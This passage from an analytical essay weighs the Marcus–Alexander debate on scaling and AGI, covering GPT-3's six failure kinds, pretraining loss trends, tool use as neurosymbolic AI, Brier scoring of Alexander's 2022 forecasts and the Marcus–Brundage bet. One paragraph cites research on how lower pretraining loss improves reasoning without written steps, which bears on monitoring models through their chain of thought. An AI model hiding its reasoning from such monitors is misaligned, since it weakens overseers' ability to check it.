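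False statements lie somewhere in between. Anyone can check a claim about a person's birthplace, but a model that never learned the fact can't work it out by reasoning. Rewarding right answers can even encourage false statements, since a guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model made false claims on 33 percent of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16 percent for o1. The newer model was still better at mathematics. Both models had to answer without looking anything up, so the figures are weak evidence about a current system with a search tool.

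### The six kinds of failure

In 2020 Marcus and Davis divided GPT-3's mistakes into six kinds. (When Marcus repeated the list in 2022, it had "practical" reasoning in place of psychological.) GPT-4 could already answer all six of the published examples by 2023, according to the reader who tried them. The kinds themselves have fared differently:

| Kind | Example from 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
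|---|---|---|
| Biological reasoning | A little grape juice kills you | Strong on exam questions, less tested on everyday ones |
| Physical reasoning | Sawing a door in half to move a table | Largely solved for problems with definite answers, weaker in pictures |
| Social reasoning | Wearing a bathing suit to court | Improved, but hard to measure |
| Object and individual tracking | Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | Close to solved when the model can keep notes |
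| Psychological reasoning | Buying Jack a top he already has | Improved, but hard to measure |
| Non sequiturs | Lemonade leads to a cremation association | Close to solved |

Non sequiturs were the first failure to become less common, and reasoning had little to do with the decline. They were already much rarer in text-davinci-002, probably because of its instruction tuning.

The clearest improvement with reasoning models was in tracking changes. A model can easily keep count of frogs on a log or follow the position of a coin if it writes down each change, and Astra did this for whole games. Models still had trouble with long sequences in 2025, such as the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but a model that can write and run a program doesn't have to make every move itself.

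Models did better at physical reasoning in text than in images. o1 got 93 percent on GPQA's physics questions, but a few months later ChatGPT's image generator was still drawing bicycles with broken chains and an airplane with two sets of wings. Biology exams are also a poor guide to how well models understand everyday biology, because they leave out questions as basic as the ones models originally failed, such as whether a dead cow will come back to life.

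The evidence is thinnest for social and psychological reasoning. Marcus and Davis could call the lawyer's bathing suit a mistake because almost everyone knows what lawyers wear, but most social questions have no agreed answer that software could check a response against. Mark and Anne's bookmark was a good test in 2023, but it has since been published, so newer models may have trained on it.

Rerunning the full 2020 list would help, if the testers included the prompts that earlier models had passed. By Marcus and Davis's own grading, GPT-3 passed four of 12 tests of biological reasoning and 17 of 43 tests of physical reasoning, which gives a baseline for a new model. But the list is haphazard, and its well-known prompts have probably entered the training data repeatedly. Some of the obscure ones might still be useful. GPT-3 failed all eight tests about what an astronaut on the moon would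 see during an eclipse. If the astronaut is on the far side, the correct answer is that the Earth is never visible from there. A tester could easily write a new version of the question set on Mars.

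## Did the gains come from scale, and how do the 2022 forecasts stand?

The models that fixed most of GPT-3's failures differed from it in at least five ways. Developers improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. They added instruction tuning and later reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. They let models use more test-time compute, the computing power used while answering, and connected them to tools such as search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers. The scaling that Alexander and Marcus argued about in 2022 accounts for only part of the change in pretraining.

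Rough estimates suggest that about half of the progress since 2024 came from outside pretraining. Only one of the five forecasts Alexander made in June 2022 has clearly come true, and three depend on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

### Progress at the same loss

The clearest comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) noted that the models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also generates much more text before it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra test-time compute.

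Ivanov made a similar comparison among downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When he held the base model's loss fixed, scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). He wasn't sure the figure would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

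The blogger nostalgebraist reached a compatible result with a different method in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the same index, the scores of the best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If the old trend would otherwise have continued, half of the progress since then is beyond what it would have produced. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

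More computing power or better tools can also raise a model's score without further training. More computing power did so for o1 on the AIME mathematics contest. Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by experts, and 38.6 percent when it could use tools. A version with several AI agents scored 44.4 percent.

### The slow years and the fast one

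Pretraining looked disappointing in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that February as its largest model so far, without training it to reason before answering. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 37 percent on the AIME math exam, up from 9 percent for GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87 percent. OpenAI charged software developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and many users could barely tell the two models apart.

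GPT-5 came out in August to a lukewarm reception. The next month, Marcus wrote in *How to Rethink A.I.*, an essay for The New York Times (2025), that scaling had "worked for a while" but had started to work less well. He also cited Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but which he thought was only moderately better.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were poor tests of larger pretraining, though. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and xAI put a large share of Grok 4's extra computing power into reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was a better test. The larger model did improve, but few customers wanted to pay its price.

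Much better evidence came in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed collection of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to use the measure in shared safety limits. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI calculates loss in the same way as the 2020 scaling laws, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next word fragment rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47.

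Most of the drop in pretraining loss after GPT-4 was recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) used the same data to argue that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The slowdown that Marcus noticed in 2025 was real, at least at OpenAI, but it didn't last.

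An unexciting explanation seems plausible to me only in part, because the evidence for it is second-hand.

According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research at once in the spring of 2026 and followed it with several larger training runs. gw called this the hypothesis to beat but did not claim it was definitely true. If it is right, part of what Marcus took for a wall was one company's trouble with its training runs, and research, as well as size, contributed a good deal to the recovery.

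Loss can fall without a larger model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a published training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 1/30,000 as much computing power as GPT-3's training, and their tests were fairly easy, so the proportions may differ for large models. But choosing better text is an improvement in method, so the gains from it can't all be credited to scale in the strict sense.

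### Reasoning without written steps

Researchers can partly isolate what pretraining contributes by stopping a model from writing out its reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), because people monitor models by reading their written reasoning. They found a strong correlation between lower loss in the base model and better reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected more evidence of this correlation.

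This is probably the best evidence for Alexander since GPT-4. Written steps can't explain the improvement, because the models didn't write any. It also fits his guess that a network trained to predict simple patterns would gradually learn deeper ones.

Pachocki goes further and thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he described reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought. On this reading, o3 scored higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI found a way to use an ability that pretrained models already had.

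Marcus's side can answer that the loss fell partly because of new methods. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without written steps. draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers more than once. If so, OpenAI changed the basic method as well as the scale.

The sources of improvement also depend on each other, so the estimate of one half is only rough. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. But a better base model can answer more of the training questions at least some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning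 more correct answers to reinforce.

### Do tools vindicate Marcus?

Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July, that the industry had quietly adopted his approach. He reasoned that a Python interpreter is a symbolic system because it applies explicit rules to variables, so a language model that calls one is neurosymbolic. Because such combinations do better than the same models without tools, as Grok 4 did on Humanity's Last Exam, he concluded that the hybrid works and scale alone doesn't.

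Marcus quoted François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, calling the combination of a code interpreter and a language model obviously neurosymbolic. He also recalled a 2018 talk in which Geoffrey Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a gas engine. Hinton said in the talk that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus pointed out that a code interpreter is such a program.

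In the essay, he repeated his claim about scale, writing that scaling up pretraining data and computing power "simply hasn't worked", because hallucinations, misalignment and reasoning errors remained. He had similarly told Hoffmann that more data did not solve the core technical problems. His point about hallucinations was well supported, and he noted that o3 had more of them than o1. His claim about reasoning has held up less well, since Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining improved reasoning even when models did not write out their steps.

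The obvious objection is that a neural network calling a program isn't the hybrid Marcus had proposed. In June 2022 he described a language model as only one component of a larger system that could store, retrieve and compare symbolic statements in memory. In o3 the network controls when code runs, writes the code and interprets the result. The interpreter contains no facts about trophies or dry cleaners. One could argue that o3 running code is like a person using a calculator, which doesn't give the person a new kind of mind.

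Some readers accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that language models were the wrong approach to the much weaker claim that they benefit from tools. The accusation is a little unfair, because in 2018 he had already called deep learning "one tool among many". He also conceded much of the objection, writing that AI would need far more integration than a bolted-on interpreter provides and that leaving language models at the core might be a mistake.

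The dispute is hard to settle by defining neurosymbolic AI, because a wider definition makes it easier for some successful system to vindicate the approach. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) calls the definition "blurry" but includes language models that write and run Python code. It quotes Marcus as saying the field covers "a very large universe". *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, likewise mentions numerous ways to build such systems.

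The same article quotes Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that methods based on learning and large amounts of computing power keep beating methods based on human knowledge. He still thinks adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". A Python interpreter is symbolic, but it wasn't built on hand-written knowledge of the world, so its success doesn't really contradict him.

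An older experiment helps explain why the combination works now. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of a huge database of common-sense rules called Cyc, asked GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into Cyc's logical language. The translation looked right at first, but it had a date touching a blue object. A symbolic system is of little use if the network gives it nonsense. Later models can write working programs because developers trained the networks much better, so a good part of the hybrid's success comes from the networks.

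Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and used symbolic world models, though he said nobody knew how robust the ability was. Astra's notes support his view that explicit symbols are useful for reasoning. But the network made up those symbols and their rules for each game, without a programmer writing them. This is closer to what Alexander expected when he wrote that some layers of pattern-matching would come to behave like logic.

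### Alexander's five forecasts

Alexander ended his second June 2022 post with five forecasts. Shortened, with the figures Marcus gave in reply, they were:

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission. | 97% | Basically agreed | True |
| 2. Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. It might, for example, beat a ten-year-old. | 66% | No figure | Open, but likely |
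| 3. The first system that most people agree is AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. | 90% | No figure | Open |
| 4. The same, and it won't involve a paradigm shift centered on deliberately adding the kind of neurosymbolic system Marcus talks about. | 66% | 20% | Open |
| 5. The same, and it won't involve any further paradigm shift, beyond the minimum needed to handle more than short pieces of text. | 40% | 10% | Open |

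The first forecast came true within a year, when Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4 was better than its predecessors. He had written in June 2022 that the real controversy was whether such improvement would be enough.

Marcus complained that the second forecast excluded almost nothing, because a "deep learning based" model could be a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen parts. The forecast also contains two standards. A current model would probably beat a ten-year-old on questions like Alexander's fifteen prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this. The other standard, "few or no embarrassing errors," is stricter, and people could disagree until 2030 about whether a model meets it.

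He objected to the word "descend" in the third because, if the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc, both sides could claim that it descended from their approach.

Marcus gave a 90 percent chance that AI needed a paradigm shift and an 80 percent chance that it needed symbol manipulation. Astral Codex Ten compared the remaining 10 and 20 percent with Alexander's figures. Marcus put the odds of reaching AGI and reliable reasoning just by scaling existing kinds of network at less than 20 percent.

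Marcus described his 80 percent as more than double the 34 percent chance Alexander gave of the fourth forecast failing. But the fourth forecast includes the third, to which Alexander gave 90 percent, so 10 of his 34 points were for an AGI that didn't descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning at all. The other 24 were for the outcome Marcus had in mind, in which people add a neurosymbolic system to deep learning, so the two were even further apart on that question.

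### Scoring the bets

Marcus accepted the fourth and fifth forecasts as bets. Alexander stopped arguing before they had agreed on stakes, a deadline or a judge, so these are bets only in a loose sense, but the probabilities can still be scored. The Brier score is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent always gets 0.25.

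| Result | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth comes true | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Fourth fails | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Fifth comes true | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Fifth fails | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Marcus stands to gain or lose more because his probabilities are more extreme. A single result wouldn't prove much about either man's judgment. Alexander gave the fourth forecast a 66 percent chance of coming true and Marcus gave it 20 percent, so if it came true, the result would favor Alexander by 3.3 to 1.

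None of these scores can be final until most people agree that some system is AGI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has claimed that Astra is, and Marcus disputes it. Even then, judges could disagree about the fourth forecast. If the first AGI is a language model that writes and runs its own programs, it is neurosymbolic by Chollet's definition, and Marcus scores 0.04. A judge who thinks the interpreter is an accessory and that no paradigm shift centered on it would give him 0.64.

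### What counts as a paradigm shift?

Marcus called this the hard part. He borrowed a short description of current methods from Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a researcher at Edinburgh, and proposed counting anything outside it as a shift. His example of a shift was the field no longer simply scaling and instead using language models as one component among others, along with a memory the system could read and write.

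A reader immediately asked whether *Memorizing Transformers*, a March 2022 paper that described a transformer with an external memory, already qualified as a paradigm shift. On a broad reading of the term, it did, three months before the bet. Current systems that keep notes, search databases and run code fit Marcus's example at least as well.

In his May 2026 post, Alexander listed the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. Two of them came after GPT-3: human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought with test-time compute in 2024. If landmarks are paradigm shifts, his fifth forecast looks wrong. The first landmark may not count against it, since OpenAI was already using human feedback in InstructGPT before he made the forecast. The second clearly came after the forecast, and it wasn't merely a way to handle longer text.

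The forecast's wording gives him a defense, because he added that the first AGI's "brain" wouldn't differ much more from 2022's AIs than those did from 2015's. The transformer appeared in 2017, so this standard seems to permit a change as large as the transformer, even though the first half of the forecast rules out any paradigm shift. A reasoning model has the same kind of network as its base model, so it easily meets the 2015 standard. A looped transformer probably does too.

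### If a new paradigm is needed, how long would it take?

Alexander argued in 2026 that a new paradigm might come soon. He based this on Lindy's law, which, given the nine years since the transformer, implies a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within the next three.

The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the 9 years that have passed are a fraction f of the gap, the whole gap is 9/f years and the remaining wait is 9/f − 9 years. The wait is longer than t years only if f is less than 9/(9 + t). Since every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of waiting longer than t years is also 9/(9 + t).

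The answer depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. The time within which the next one has a 25 percent chance of arriving is always a third of the time since the last, so Alexander's own list gives very different results:

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years |
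| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years |

Someone who thinks AI needs an advance as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, the early network with layers between input and output, has no reason to accept the three-year figure. The rule also misses badly on one gap in the list. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 landmark, it would have implied a 25 percent chance of the next one by 1979, but that came in 2010. The rule implied a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long, so the miss doesn't refute it.

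For a gap of about a decade, the result depends less on the rule itself. Alexander also wrote that growing numbers of researchers tend to keep the time between advances roughly constant. That is hard to reconcile with Lindy's law, under which each year without an advance makes the next one seem further off. But if advances arrive at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least one within three years is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28 percent, which is close to his figure.

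A more serious problem is that one advance may not be enough. Marcus expects AGI to take several more breakthroughs, and in 2022 he cited a list of challenges from Yann LeCun, any one of which might need a radical innovation. At the same constant rate, the chance of two advances within three years is only about 4 percent. Alexander's 25 percent is also the chance of any discovery as large as the transformer. Such a discovery might have little to do with whatever is missing, so the chance of the right one has to be lower.

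He also anticipated the objection that a new method takes time to develop. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time went into building bigger computers and models, which companies now have. That seems reasonable if the new method runs well on existing chips.

His basic point still holds despite these problems. Needing a new idea doesn't mean waiting a long time for it. Marcus agrees, and told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more".

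### Marcus's other bets

Marcus's "GPT-10" promise still stands, but nobody is building the plain, enormous model it requires. He first proposed its film-comprehension test in 2014, before GPT existed.

Marcus has also offered Elon Musk several bets. In 2022 he offered to bet $100,000 that AGI wouldn't exist by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that the stake had reached $500,000 by June 3. Marcus reported that month that Musk hadn't replied. When Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus published that offer as an open letter in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He would very probably have won the second bet. The first has three years to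 run and looks much riskier for him than it did in 2022.

His bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, has proper terms. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks on December 30, 2024:

1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations.
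4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

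If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The terms allow any architecture and any tools, so a win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general ability but wouldn't show that scale had produced it.

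In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may have been a strict reading even then. Astra had just mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, although the task of playing "almost any new video game" covers far more than small grid puzzles. Claude's formally checked proof about invariant subspaces in December is relevant to the ninth and tenth tasks, but one proof isn't enough for the tenth, which requires success on 20 papers out of 20.

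Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91 percent. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89 percent chance of doing each one to give him those odds. In January 2025, forecasters gave him 17 percent on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, though they were almost certain that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030. The prizewinning book, the screenplay and the Nobel-level discovery are the hardest tasks for judges to agree on, and Brundage loses if they reject all three, even if AI does the other seven perfectly.
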